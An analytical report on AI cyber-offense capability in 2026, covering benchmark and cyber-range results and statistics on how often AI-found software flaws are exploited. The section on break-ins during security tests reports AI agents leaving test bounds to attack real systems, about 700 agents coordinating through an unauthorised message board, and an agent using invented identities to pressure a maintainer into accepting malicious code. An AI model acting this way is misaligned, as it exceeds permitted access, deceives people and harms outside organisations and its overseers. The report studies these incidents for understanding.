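Later models improved on these results more gradually. *GPT-5.6 vs Claude Mythos for Cybersecurity*, by the security vendor Penligent, reproduces OpenAI's comparison of ExploitBench scores: 73.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 74.2% for Mythos Preview and 78% for Mythos 5. These scores presumably include credit for partial progress, since Mythos Preview had fully exploited only 44% of the flaws. By the summer, OpenAI had nearly matched Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release in April. In September, Anthropic reported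 that Mythos 5.1 did at least as well as Mythos 5 across its internal cyber tests.

The flaws in these benchmarks had all been found before, but Mythos Preview has also built exploits for flaws it found itself. One was in wolfSSL, an encryption library used on billions of devices. Anthropic says the exploit would have let an attacker host a convincing fake bank website. The developers have since patched the flaw.

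### Tests of whole intrusions

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model has to link many steps into one attack. The first two ranges were The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a corporate network, and Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. In May 2026, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. No model had completed Cooling Tower before. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

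The same model solved all of the institute's longest self-contained tasks, which would take a human expert eight to twelve hours, on every attempt. One reason it still failed at some of the intrusions may be that small chances of failure add up over many steps. A model with a 98% chance of getting through each of 32 steps, and no ability to retry, would complete the whole attack only about 52% of the time. In practice, a model can often go back and try something else, but this takes more computing.

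AI systems do better with a larger computing budget. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 and found that performance rose by a similar amount each time the budget was multiplied, with no sign of levelling off. In May, UK AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens (small units of text) per attempt and thought the newest models would do better with more. Some of the failed attempts might therefore have succeeded with a larger budget.

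Both ranges were much easier to attack than a typical company's network, though. They were small, undefended networks, and the model started with access to them. UK AISI acknowledged in April that its ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools, and that a model faced no penalty for actions that would set off an alert.

UK AISI has since built three harder ranges with stronger security measures. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported results from them in December. The measures include real-time antivirus software, signed network traffic and patched machines, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). On a range called Doing Life, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10. Neither model finished the hardest range, Zero Energy.

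Each model made only ten attempts, so the difference between them could easily be chance. More importantly, Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did about as well as a restricted model released in June, and Kimi is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The completion rates also show that automatic defences make intrusions harder but not impossible. These rates can't be compared directly with the 6 in 10 from May, because the networks are different as well as better protected.

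Mythos 5 is no longer Anthropic's strongest model. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3% on another benchmark, CyScenarioBench, compared with 61.7% for Mythos 5.1. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber scored 61%, but the two companies' models faced different sets of tasks, so their scores aren't comparable. Independent results for the newest models may become harder to get. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reports that UK AISI was left out of pre-release testing of Mythos 5.1, the first time this had happened with an Anthropic model.

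### How a defended network differs

A model on a test range without alarms can try one approach after another until something works. On a real network, an early mistake might alert a security team, which could disconnect the machine, change the passwords and fix the flaw. The attacker would then lose access and perhaps the exploit too. A completion rate of 3 in 10 on the range could therefore overstate the danger to a well-monitored bank.

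A success rate of 3 in 10 may be enough for a criminal with thousands of possible victims. Someone who attacks many small clinics doesn't need to succeed at any particular one, and few clinics have staff watching for alerts at night. How much a failed attack matters depends on whether anybody notices it and whether the attacker can move on to another target.

Real networks are also full of unusual configurations that no benchmark designer would think to include. These can defeat an exploit that worked in the laboratory, but they can also create openings. UK AISI set several models to attack a staging copy of its own cloud system, protected by the kind of detection tools it uses in production. One model found that an ordinary user could reach other users' work and data by combining five steps. The institute's engineers could follow the route but thought a routine review would probably have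 missed it. The search cost less than £150 in computing. The detection tools flagged some of the models' attempts, but the test is still stronger evidence about real systems than a success on a purpose-built range.

The security company Irregular has also moved its tests to real systems. Its benchmark, *FrontierCyber*, uses actual products with their defences in place and no planted flaws. In these tests, GPT-5.6 Sol found several previously unknown flaws in widely used software and mobile devices, some potentially serious. However, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* notes that GPT-5.5 had already found the most severe ones, and that the newer model cost about as much per success or slightly more.

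Public tests have begun to include defensive software, alerts and real configurations, but they still represent human defenders poorly. People can investigate an alert, change the network during an attack and learn from the first attempt. An AI system's completion rate on a cyber range can't measure the share of attacks a competent security team would stop in time, which is what a defender would most like to know.

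Most of these tests also leave out human help for the attacker, which could make AI look less dangerous than it is. In May, Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that people who used the models in real environments found that the models might still need considerable human expertise. A skilled attacker could supply that expertise where a model gets stuck. In September, Anthropic similarly judged that Mythos 5.1 could give meaningful help with known attack techniques but still depended on people to complete large operations, although it was carrying out more and more tasks on its own.

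### Break-ins during security tests

In the summer of 2026, several AI companies found that models in security tests had entered real systems outside the test. The incidents were unplanned, but they are some of the only public evidence of what the models can do against live targets.

The largest case was in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, examined the incident in August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated communicated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. METR thought they mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored.

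Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, from September, covers four cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that they had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted signs that the systems were real. Meta confirmed to CNN in August that a similar break-in had occurred, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems.

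UK AISI had an incident of its own, and its *Incident Report* is useful because it gives the number of attempts as well as the failures. The report covers 122 runs of one security challenge, with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, across 9 of its 43 runs, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

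In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used invented identities to pressure a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. The institute found no harm, but warned that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on someone being vigilant. This agent was trying to deceive a person, so finding and fixing more software flaws would not have stopped it.

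The conditions were unusually favourable to such behaviour. UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the companies' misuse filters. OpenAI says the instructions named the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits. But UK AISI had not explicitly told the agents not to use the internet for attacks or to deceive people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to think the challenge had no permitted solution. But agents also went out of bounds in runs where they had what they needed.

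The unauthorised activity began on 25 July. The institute discovered it on the morning of 28 July, after a general security monitor raised an alert when data left a test machine through an anonymity network. Staff shut down all of the runs within an hour. Ordinary monitoring could therefore detect the agents' activity, but it took up to three days, and nobody had set up monitoring for the test itself.

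The incidents show that current models can sometimes get into live systems that nobody prepared for them, which the range results alone could not establish. They don't show how often a model would succeed against a target an attacker chose. Companies investigated and published these cases because something had gone wrong, and they usually didn't say how many other live systems the agents had tried and failed to enter. Hundreds of agents working together on Hugging Face was also a much larger effort than one agent working alone.

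The incidents also aren't evidence that criminals have been using models this way. The companies and testers themselves gave the agents hacking tasks, often with safeguards off and with more computing power than most criminal groups could easily pay for. UK AISI saw no clear indication of similar activity outside tests. The release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November removed one of those differences, because an attacker can now run a model of roughly Mythos 5's ability without asking any company for access.

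## How often are AI-found flaws used in attacks?

Attackers are known to have used about 1% of the published flaws that researchers found with AI's help. The rate is about the same for all published flaws, which suggests that flaws found with AI are not unusually useful to attackers. But the 1% figure is based on only 14 exploited flaws, and it leaves out any that attackers found with AI and kept secret.

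### How VulnCheck counted

In April 2026, about a week after Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, Garrity searched the whole CVE catalogue for the word "Anthropic" because people kept asking him what the project had found. The search, published by VulnCheck, returned 75 records. Of these, 35 described flaws in Anthropic's own tools or in products that connect to them. The other 40 credited Anthropic's researchers or an outside firm working with them, and of those, 28 were for flaws in Firefox and nine for flaws in wolfSSL.

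Garrity kept adding to this list. Meanwhile, the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative started its own list of flaws found with AI, which was not limited to Anthropic. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, merged the two lists and looked up every flaw in VulnCheck's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities.

The catalogue had evidence that attackers had used 14 of the 1,061 flaws in the merged list, or 1.3%. VulnCheck had itself seen attackers use four of the 14 against its "canaries", real vulnerable machines that it watches for attacks. Garrity compared the 1.3% with a rate of 1.4% for all flaws in the same six months and concluded that the data did not suggest AI-found flaws were inherently more likely to be exploited.

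VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), the longer version of the study, lists 11 products in which attackers have exploited AI-found flaws. They range from Microsoft Windows and the Linux kernel to the website software Ghost and little-known programs such as ChanCMS. Garrity thought it was too early to say which makers or products were most at risk, and 14 flaws across 11 products are hardly enough to show a pattern.

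Only one of the 14 was credited to Anthropic at that point, so nearly all of them must have come from the Berkeley list. The 14 included a flaw in Apache ActiveMQ, a program that passes messages between other programs. In Garrity's *The First CVE Wave* (2026), Naveen Sunkavally, the security researcher who found the flaw, says he gave Claude a couple of basic prompts and a test system where it could check its ideas. He called the result "80% Claude with 20% gift-wrapping by a human". CISA later added the flaw to its own catalogue.

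"AI-found" is therefore a loose label that covers both flaws found by an agent searching on its own and flaws found by an expert who asks a chatbot for a first look at some code. Anthropic's model did most of the work on the ActiveMQ flaw, but the discovery was Sunkavally's, so a list of flaws credited to Anthropic would omit it.

When Garrity updated the count for Anthropic in November, VulnCheck had evidence of attacks on two (0.45%) of the 442 CVEs he attributed to the company.

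### The two exploited flaws credited to Anthropic

The first of the two flaws (CVE-2026-26980) is in Ghost, which many organisations use to publish blogs and newsletters. Ghost's developers patched it in February 2026. Intertec Systems' *CVE-2026-26980 Ghost Exploited to Hijack 700+ Sites for ClickFix Attacks* (2026) dates the first observed attacks to 7 May, more than two months after the patch. When Garrity made his first list in April, none of the flaws on it would have been exploited.

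The attackers broke into hundreds of websites, including some that belonged to Harvard, Oxford and the search company DuckDuckGo, and used them to spread malicious software to visitors. These findings come from the Chinese security company Qianxin, as reported in SecurityWeek's *Ghost CMS Vulnerability Exploited to Hack Over 700 Websites* (2026). The campaign counts as one flaw in Garrity's rate, as it would if attackers had tried the flaw only once, on a decoy, so an exploitation rate of 1% could go with very little harm or a great deal.

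Garrity presents Ghost as the one exploited flaw among the CVEs from Project Glasswing. But Ghost's patch came out two months before Anthropic announced the project, and so did the CVEs for 22 of the Firefox flaws on his April list. His count is better read as covering flaws that Anthropic's researchers and their collaborators have found with any Claude model, so readers can learn little from it about Mythos Preview in particular.

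The second flaw (CVE-2026-61500) is in Rejetto HFS, a program for sharing files from one's own computer (NVD, *CVE-2026-61500 Detail*). Sources disagree about whether it has been exploited. VulnCheck counted the flaw as exploited by 9 November. On 26 November, the vulnerability tracker OffSeq (2026) had no report of exploitation from any source and had recorded no attacks on its own sensors, although exploit code was public. VulnCheck may have better information, and OffSeq warns that a lack of evidence doesn't mean a flaw is safe. If this flaw is not counted, the rate for Anthropic's flaws falls from 0.45% to 0.23%.

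### How much can 14 flaws show?

Chance matters a great deal when a single disputed case can halve a rate. The table gives a 95% range for each count, which covers roughly the underlying rates that could easily have produced that number of exploited flaws.

| Flaws counted | Number | Exploited | Rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI-found flaws, July 2026 | 1,061 | 14 | 1.3% | 0.8% to 2.2% |
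| Credited to Anthropic, July 2026 | 126 | 1 | 0.8% | 0.1% to 4.4% |
| Credited to Anthropic, November 2026 | 442 | 2 | 0.45% | 0.1% to 1.6% |

The observed rate for Anthropic's flaws fell by almost half between July and November, but the ranges are far too wide to show that the true rate fell. The figures also don't establish that attackers are less interested in Anthropic's flaws than in other AI-found ones. If the true rate for Anthropic's flaws were 1.3%, we would expect about six exploited flaws among 442, but there would still be about a 7% chance of seeing two or fewer. This is at most a hint of a difference, and the newer flaws in the November count have also had less time to attract attackers.

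The July result for all AI-found flaws is firmer. If attackers had already used, say, 5% of the flaws on the list, VulnCheck's catalogue would probably have shown it. But the result is too imprecise to show that AI-found flaws are exploited at the same rate as others. The true rate could be about 40% lower than the general rate of 1.4%, or more than 50% higher.

Detecting even a large difference would take more data. Suppose attackers use 1% of ordinary flaws and 2% of AI-found flaws. A researcher would need about 2,300 flaws of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. That is more than twice as many AI-found flaws as Garrity had.

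### Comparing flaws of the same age

The general rate of 1.4% is also a poor comparison for the AI-found flaws. Garrity calculated it by dividing the 495 flaws that entered VulnCheck's catalogue in the first half of 2026 by the number of CVEs published in those months, which works out at roughly 35,000. But for 148 of the 495, the first evidence of an attack came more than a year after the flaw was published. Most of the AI-found flaws were probably much newer, so attackers had had less time to use them.

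A fairer comparison for the AI-found flaws is with other flaws published in the same six months. Garrity does not give the exploitation rate for that group, but his numbers imply a range. Roughly 200 of the new flaws had evidence of exploitation within a month of publication. The total can't be much above 350, because only about 350 of the 495 had evidence within a year of publication, and some of those date from 2025. Attackers had therefore used roughly 0.6% to 1.0% of the new flaws.

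The 1.3% rate for AI-found flaws is above that range. Chance could explain the gap, since the 95% range for AI-found flaws goes down to 0.8%. Some flaws on the Berkeley list may also be older than 2026, which would have given attackers more time. Still, Garrity's data fit a modestly higher rate for AI-found flaws at least as well as they fit his conclusion of no difference.

If AI-found flaws are exploited at a higher rate than flaws in general, AI may not be the reason. As Google's analysts pointed out, researchers tend to aim AI agents at important software. Attackers tend to target such software too. The general rate, meanwhile, depends heavily on content management systems, the programs that run many websites. These systems accounted for a third of the 495 exploited flaws, and many of those were in add-ons for WordPress. A better test would pair each AI-found flaw with another flaw in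 the same product from the same month, and follow both for a year.

### What the records miss

**Late evidence.** The 1.3% will almost certainly rise for the flaws already on the list. Half of the flaws that entered VulnCheck's catalogue in early 2026 did so at least 80 days after publication. If AI-found flaws follow the same pattern, a count made 80 days after publication would miss about half of those that attackers eventually use. (Part of the delay is in noticing attacks.)

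Many AI-found flaws were younger than that when Garrity counted them. Project Glasswing began in April, and Microsoft and OpenAI announced their own bug-hunting systems in May (CyberScoop, *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs*, 2026). In *Disclosed CVEs* (2026), Emberson found a jump in serious flaws from notable organisations in June, the last month of the study. CyberScoop also reports that attackers were not exploiting AI-found flaws any faster than others, but Garrity compared only the share exploited, and 14 cases would be too few to show much about speed.

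The true number of AI-found flaws is surely higher than Garrity's count of 1,061, perhaps much higher, because he can't identify AI-found flaws when nobody mentioned AI. There is no standard label for AI discovery, so he relies on advisories and on credits, which each issuer of CVEs writes in its own way.

The real rate is probably lower than 1.3%, because Garrity is more likely to have missed AI-found flaws that attackers never used. Once attackers use a flaw, security firms and journalists look into its history and may report that an AI agent found it. Few people investigate a flaw that attackers ignored. If he had missed half of the AI-found flaws at random, he would have missed about half of the exploited ones too, and the rate would be about right despite the low count.

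**Fixes without a CVE.** Garrity's rate also leaves out flaws that never get a CVE, including many that cloud companies fix in their own services. Some patched flaws in open-source software also lack a CVE. In late May, Anthropic knew of 97 patched flaws among those it had reported to open-source projects, and nine of them had neither a CVE nor a GitHub advisory.

For cloud services, the omission probably makes AI discovery look more dangerous than it is. Customers have nothing to install, so an attacker who hears about the flaw after the fix has no unpatched machines to target. Quiet fixes in open-source software are less reassuring, because users still have to install the new version and may not realise it is urgent.

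**Unpublished findings.** Garrity's 442 CVEs are few compared with the 37,966 open-source findings on Anthropic's November dashboard. The 129,000 flaws that Anthropic reports from its Glasswing partners are even harder to trace, because a company that finds a flaw in its own product may not mention Anthropic in the CVE record. Nobody knows what attackers will do with these flaws once they are public. Anthropic reports the most severe findings first, so the rest may be less attractive to attackers. But they may also include flaws in neglected projects whose users are slow to install patches.

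If the rate stayed at 1.3%, another 10,000 published flaws would mean roughly 130 more exploited ones. Attackers might not have the time or need to use that many, in which case the rate would fall. Even with a low or falling rate, attacks could still increase if the number of published flaws grew quickly enough.

VulnCheck's catalogue depends on somebody noticing an attack and reporting it. Patchstack was the first to report attacks on 70 of the flaws added in the first half of 2026, more than any other organisation, and Wordfence was first for another 20. Both companies protect WordPress sites, so they are well placed to notice an attack that hits thousands of sites at once. They are much less likely to notice a spy who briefly uses a flaw against a few government ministries.

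Catalogues also differ in what they include. VulnCheck saw attackers use 61 of the 495 flaws against its canaries, and CISA had listed only 12 of those 61. Markovic reports that Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, far fewer than VulnCheck counted in six months. Garrity used the largest of these three catalogues, so checking the same 1,061 flaws against either of the others would probably have given a rate below 1.3%. The true rate could still be higher than 1.3%, because even the largest catalogue misses unreported attacks.

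### The BeyondTrust case

A flaw that attackers did use shows the limits of the rate more clearly. BeyondTrust sells software that lets support staff and suppliers log in to a company's computers from outside. Hacktron AI's research agent, an AI working without human direction, found a serious flaw in two BeyondTrust products (CVE-2026-1731), which became public in February 2026.

Google Threat Intelligence Group saw one cluster of attackers exploiting the flaw within four days of its disclosure, and five more within seven days. Google uses "cluster" to mean activity that seems to come from the same source, so the six clusters may not be separate groups. According to Markovic, the attackers gained further privileges on the machines they entered, stole data and installed malicious software, including programs that mine cryptocurrency at the victim's expense.

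The case shows that AI can find flaws attackers want. A customer who installed security updates once a month could easily have been too late. However, Mascellino reports that Google considers confirmed attacks on AI-found flaws an early indicator and not yet an established trend, which is reasonable given how few there are. Attackers took more than two months to use the Ghost flaw, or at least to be noticed using it, so the four days in the BeyondTrust case may not be typical.

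It is harder to say whether the AI agent left BeyondTrust's customers better or worse off, because that depends on when attackers would have found the flaw on their own. If they would have found it soon, they could have used it before there was a patch, so the agent's discovery gave customers a chance to protect themselves. If nobody else would have found it for ten years, the disclosure put customers who were slow to patch at risk years earlier than they would have been. The speed of the attacks doesn't show which is true, because they came after the disclosure.

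It also doesn't show that the attackers used AI. Google's analysts suggest that attackers in general may be using language models to study patches and announcements. But long before they had such help, skilled people could exploit a newly announced flaw within days.

### Flaws that attackers find and keep

Researchers found the BeyondTrust, Ghost and ActiveMQ flaws before attackers did and reported them to the makers. The same is true of nearly every flaw in Garrity's data, because researchers who want credit publish their discoveries and attackers don't. His 1.3% therefore measures how often attackers use flaws that researchers found with AI and made public, not whether AI helps attackers.

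Suppose researchers use AI to find 1,000 flaws in software that clinics run. The makers publish patches, and attackers use 13 of the flaws against clinics that haven't installed the patches. The exploitation rate is 1.3%. Now suppose a criminal group uses a similar AI system to find 50 other flaws in the same software, tells nobody, and uses all 50 to steal patients' records. The measured exploitation rate for AI-found flaws is still 1.3%, although attackers are now using 63 flaws instead of 13.

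The figure may not change even after the clinics discover the thefts. An investigator works out how the criminals got in, the maker publishes a patch, and the flaw gets a CVE and is listed in a catalogue of exploited flaws. But the CVE record credits the investigator, who may have no way of knowing that the criminals used AI. The flaw then counts towards the exploitation rate for all flaws but not the rate for AI-found ones. If this happened often, attackers' growing use of AI could narrow the gap between the two rates, or even push the general rate above the rate for AI-found flaws.

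Criminals also look for a way into a particular kind of system and stop when they find one that works, whereas a researcher who scans a thousand projects reports whatever turns up, including many flaws that no attacker would bother with. Criminals may therefore use far more than 1% of the flaws they find, and applying Garrity's rate to those flaws would badly underestimate the danger from each one.

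The low rate of use also doesn't prove that the published flaws never mattered. Attackers may have used few of them because the patches worked. Firefox, which made up most of Garrity's first list, normally updates itself, so an attacker who studies its latest fixes has few unpatched browsers to target. Some of those flaws might have been valuable to attackers if Mozilla had not fixed them first, in which case the low rate would be partly a result of AI helping defenders.

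Nobody knows how many flaws attackers find with AI and keep secret, but the number is probably not zero. Different researchers already find the same flaws independently, and nothing prevents a criminal with a capable model from finding them too. Google has identified an attacker with an exploit for an undisclosed flaw, and it believes AI helped develop the exploit. Google's discovery may have stopped a large attack.

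## Are attacks on software flaws rising, and is AI the cause?

Attackers used more flaws in 2026 than in 2025, but estimates of the increase range from about 10% to almost 70%. AI probably explains much of the growth in published flaws. It is harder to tell how much AI contributed to the attacks, because several other things changed over the same months.

The general totals can include flaws that criminals found with AI and kept secret, which the rate for AI-found flaws cannot. However, the totals count flaws, not attacks or victims.

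### How fast the number of published flaws is growing

Mascellino reports that Google Threat Intelligence Group counted 5,045 newly published flaws in January 2026, 10,477 in July and 10,740 in August. The number had already been growing for years. *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation* (Greig, 2026) cites CISA figures showing that submissions to the US National Vulnerability Database grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025, or about 29% a year. In the first three months of 2026, submissions were a third higher than a year earlier, so growth was still close to the old trend. At 29% a year, January's 5,045 flaws would have risen to only about 5,900 by August. Most of the extra growth therefore seems to have come after March, and Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April.

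Growth in new CVEs has continued since August. In September, experts projected 96,000 for the whole of 2026. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the count had passed 100,000 by 18 November. Google's data imply about 61,000 by the end of August, so roughly 39,000 were added in the next eleven weeks, or about 15,000 a month. This is a rough estimate because organisations count CVEs slightly differently.

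The timing suggests that AI is responsible for the increase, but few of the additional flaws are recorded as AI-found. The number of CVEs rose by 45%, or about 11,000 flaws, from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026. The 1,061 AI-found flaws on Garrity's list could account for at most a tenth of that increase. The true share is surely higher, because people who find flaws don't have to say they used AI.

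Epoch AI (2026) considers it almost certain that easier discovery explains some of the summer's rise in severe flaws, but thinks more people may also have been looking. Many of them presumably started because of the publicity about AI. Epoch AI also warns that old counts change as people amend the records. For example, its highest monthly count of severe flaws from before Mythos Preview has since risen from roughly 440 to roughly 490, which makes the later increase look a little smaller.

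### Two counts of exploited flaws

Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. VulnCheck counted 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, which Garrity calculates is 10% more than in the previous six months. For a comparison closer to Google's, VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) gives 884 for all of 2025.

In the most recent count, KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) finds that CISA added 324 flaws to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2026 up to 27 November, 45% more than the report's figure of 224 for 2025. The 224 probably covers 2025 only up to the same date, because VulnCheck counts 245 CISA additions for the whole year.

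The periods differ in length, so monthly rates are easier to compare:

| Count | 2025, per month | 2026, per month | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, exploited flaws | 10.6 | 17.6 | up 67% |
| Google, exploited flaws it rates high risk | 2.3 | 9.4 | four times as many |
| Google, zero-days | about 8 | about 11 | up by roughly 40% |
| CISA, additions to its catalogue | 20.4 | 29.8 | up 46% |
| VulnCheck, newly exploited flaws | 73.7 | 82.5 | up 12% |

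Google's increase is too large to be chance. If attackers took up flaws at random times, the 95% range for the increase would be about 30% to 110%. VulnCheck's 12% increase is close to what chance alone could produce, and its monthly counts are very uneven. June 2025 accounted for 165 of that year's 884 flaws.

The rise in Google's count comes entirely from high-risk flaws. Markovic reports 28 of these in 2025 and 75 in the first eight months of 2026. That leaves 99 exploited flaws with other ratings in 2025 and 66 in 2026, or 8.25 a month in both periods. A Google analyst told Greig that attackers can exploit a high-risk flaw reliably, usually on a wide scale, and with a notable direct effect on the target. The change is therefore worse for defenders than the overall 67% rise suggests. Google's analysts might have rated some flaws higher because attackers were using them, but that would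 not explain why the total rose.

The rise in VulnCheck's count came from different software, namely content management systems and AI products. Content management systems had 163 newly exploited flaws in all of 2025 and about 165 in the first half of 2026 alone. AI products had 14 and 28 over the same periods. In all other software combined, newly exploited flaws fell from about 59 a month to about 50. These comparisons hold only if VulnCheck classified products the same way in both periods.

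Zero-days are up by more than the press coverage implies. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, calls the rise from eight to 11 a month marginal. But Computer Weekly reports that Google's annual count has usually been between 60 and 100 since the pandemic, with 90 in 2025 and a record 100 in 2023. At 11 a month, the total for 2026 would be about 130. Much of the increase comes from August, which had 22, while the other seven months averaged between nine and ten.

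Google's researchers attribute most of the growth in exploitation to n-days, flaws that already had a patch. Subtracting the zero-days from Google's totals leaves between two and three n-days a month in 2025 and between six and seven in 2026. N-days therefore account for a little over half of the increase, and zero-days for the rest.

### Why one share is 0.23% and the other 1.4%

Google reports that attackers exploited 0.23% of the flaws published in 2026. VulnCheck's figure for the first half of the year is six times as high, at 1.4%, because the two organisations count different things.

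Google divides the number of flaws both published and exploited in the eight months by the number published in those months. VulnCheck's ratio also counts older flaws that attackers first exploited in the period. Excluding the 148 that were more than a year old lowers VulnCheck's ratio from 1.4% to about 1.0%.

The rest of the gap comes mostly from how widely each organisation looks. VulnCheck found evidence of exploitation for 422 of the more than 40,000 flaws published in 2025, according to BriefGlance's *VulnCheck Report* (2026). Google counted 127 for that year. VulnCheck collects reports from many organisations, 79 of which were each the first to report an exploited flaw in early 2026. Its catalogue also includes attacks on little-known products and attempted attacks on decoys, which harmed nobody. Google's list is probably a better guide to the attacks that large organisations face,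 while VulnCheck's is probably a better guide to what might hit a small clinic's website.

The danger can grow even when the share of published flaws that attackers use is falling. VulnCheck's ratio has fallen by almost half since the second half of 2023, when it was 2.7%. Suppose makers publish 1,000 flaws one year and attackers use 20 of them, and the next year makers publish 3,000 and attackers use 30. The share has halved, from 2% to 1%, but defenders have ten more exploited flaws to deal with.

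### Are attackers getting faster?

Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, publishes the best-known measure of how quickly attackers exploit software flaws. The mean time to exploit fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus one day in 2024 and an estimated minus seven days in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. A negative figure means that, on average, the attack came before the patch. Kutscher (2026) concludes in *M-Trends 2026* that attackers now routinely exploit flaws before a patch is released.

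A negative mean is not enough to show this, because one very early attack can outweigh several later ones. Suppose a security firm tracks five exploited flaws each year:

| | Days from patch to first attack | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 10, 15, 20, 25, 30 | 20 | 20 |
| Second year | −160, 20, 30, 35, 40 | −7 | 30 |

The median time attackers took to exploit a flaw rose by ten days. The mean fell by 27 days, but only because one group had been using a flaw for 160 days before its patch came out.

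Other Mandiant data better supports Kutscher's conclusion. The three flaws that attackers exploited most often in its 2025 investigations were all zero-days, in business software from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft. But Mandiant investigates serious break-ins, so its cases probably include more skilled attackers than a typical clinic would face.

VulnCheck measures from the day a CVE is published and includes flaws that are many years old. Its median delay is therefore much longer, but it also fell, from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. Over the same period, the share of flaws that attackers had exploited by publication day dropped from 28.9% to 23.4%. One number suggests that attackers are getting faster and the other that they are getting slower. The full breakdown explains how both can be true:

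| First evidence of exploitation | 2025 (884 flaws) | First half of 2026 (495 flaws) |
|---|---|---|
| By publication day | 29% | 23% |
| 1 to 31 days after | 9% | 15% |
| 32 to 365 days after | 26% | 32% |
| More than a year after | 36% | 30% |

The earliest and latest groups shrank, and those between them grew. The median fell because fewer of the exploited flaws were very old. The drop in the earliest group may not be the start of a trend, because its share was 23.6% in 2024, almost the same as in 2026. VulnCheck also cautions that not all flaws exploited on publication day are zero-days.

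The median delay can also fall without any attacker working faster. Suppose attackers normally start using ten of each year's new flaws immediately and another ten two years later. Each year, half of the flaws they start using are new and half are two years old, so the median delay is one year. If the number of new flaws then doubles and attackers immediately use 20 of them, 20 of the 30 flaws they start using that year are new, and the median falls to zero. CVE volume grew by 45% in six months, so this effect probably explains part of the fall in VulnCheck's median.

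Garrity counted about 200 flaws exploited within a month of publication for the first half of 2026, barely changed from 196 for 2024 and 194 for 2025. (The earlier figures must be half-yearly too, because VulnCheck's breakdown for all of 2025 has 334.) Attackers were exploiting slightly fewer flaws by publication day, but more soon afterwards. In those six months, 75 flaws had their first evidence of exploitation between one and 31 days after publication, compared with 80 in all of 2025. This rise fits Google's finding that n-days are driving the increase. For a clinic that takes a few weeks to install patches, it is probably the most worrying change in VulnCheck's data.

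Rapid7, another security company, measures the delay until CISA lists a flaw. It found that the median fell from 8.5 days in 2024 to 5 in 2025, and the mean from 61 days to 28.5. But the delay would also shrink if CISA listed flaws faster, even if attackers behaved as before. VulnCheck found almost no change in timing between those two years.

### How often attackers get in through a flaw

Breach investigations can show more directly than counts of flaws how often attackers use those flaws to get in. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) reports that attackers got in through a software flaw in 31% of breaches and by abusing stolen passwords and other credentials in 13%. A year earlier, the figures were 20% and 22%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR*. The 2026 edition is the first in the report's 19 years in which flaws were the most common way in.

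The 31% comes from a set of 19,905 breaches that excludes those caused by staff errors or insider misuse. The rate varies by industry. Verizon gives 38% for manufacturing and 20% for healthcare.

Other companies investigate different victims and get different rankings. In Mandiant's cases, exploits were the most common way in for the sixth year in a row, at 32%. In Rapid7's 2025 cases, attackers most often logged in to accounts that lacked a second security check (43.9%), while exploitation accounted for 24.6% (Rapid7, 2026). In early 2026, exploitation rose to 38% and became the most common way in for Rapid7's cases too.

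The share of break-ins that use software flaws can rise without any increase in exploitation. If attackers break into 20 companies through flaws and 80 by other means, flaws account for 20% of break-ins. If the 80 then falls to 45, perhaps because companies protect their passwords better, the share rises to 31% even though attackers still broke into only 20 companies through flaws. Verizon's percentages are therefore good evidence that flaws have become more important relative to other methods, but weaker evidence that attackers exploit them more often.

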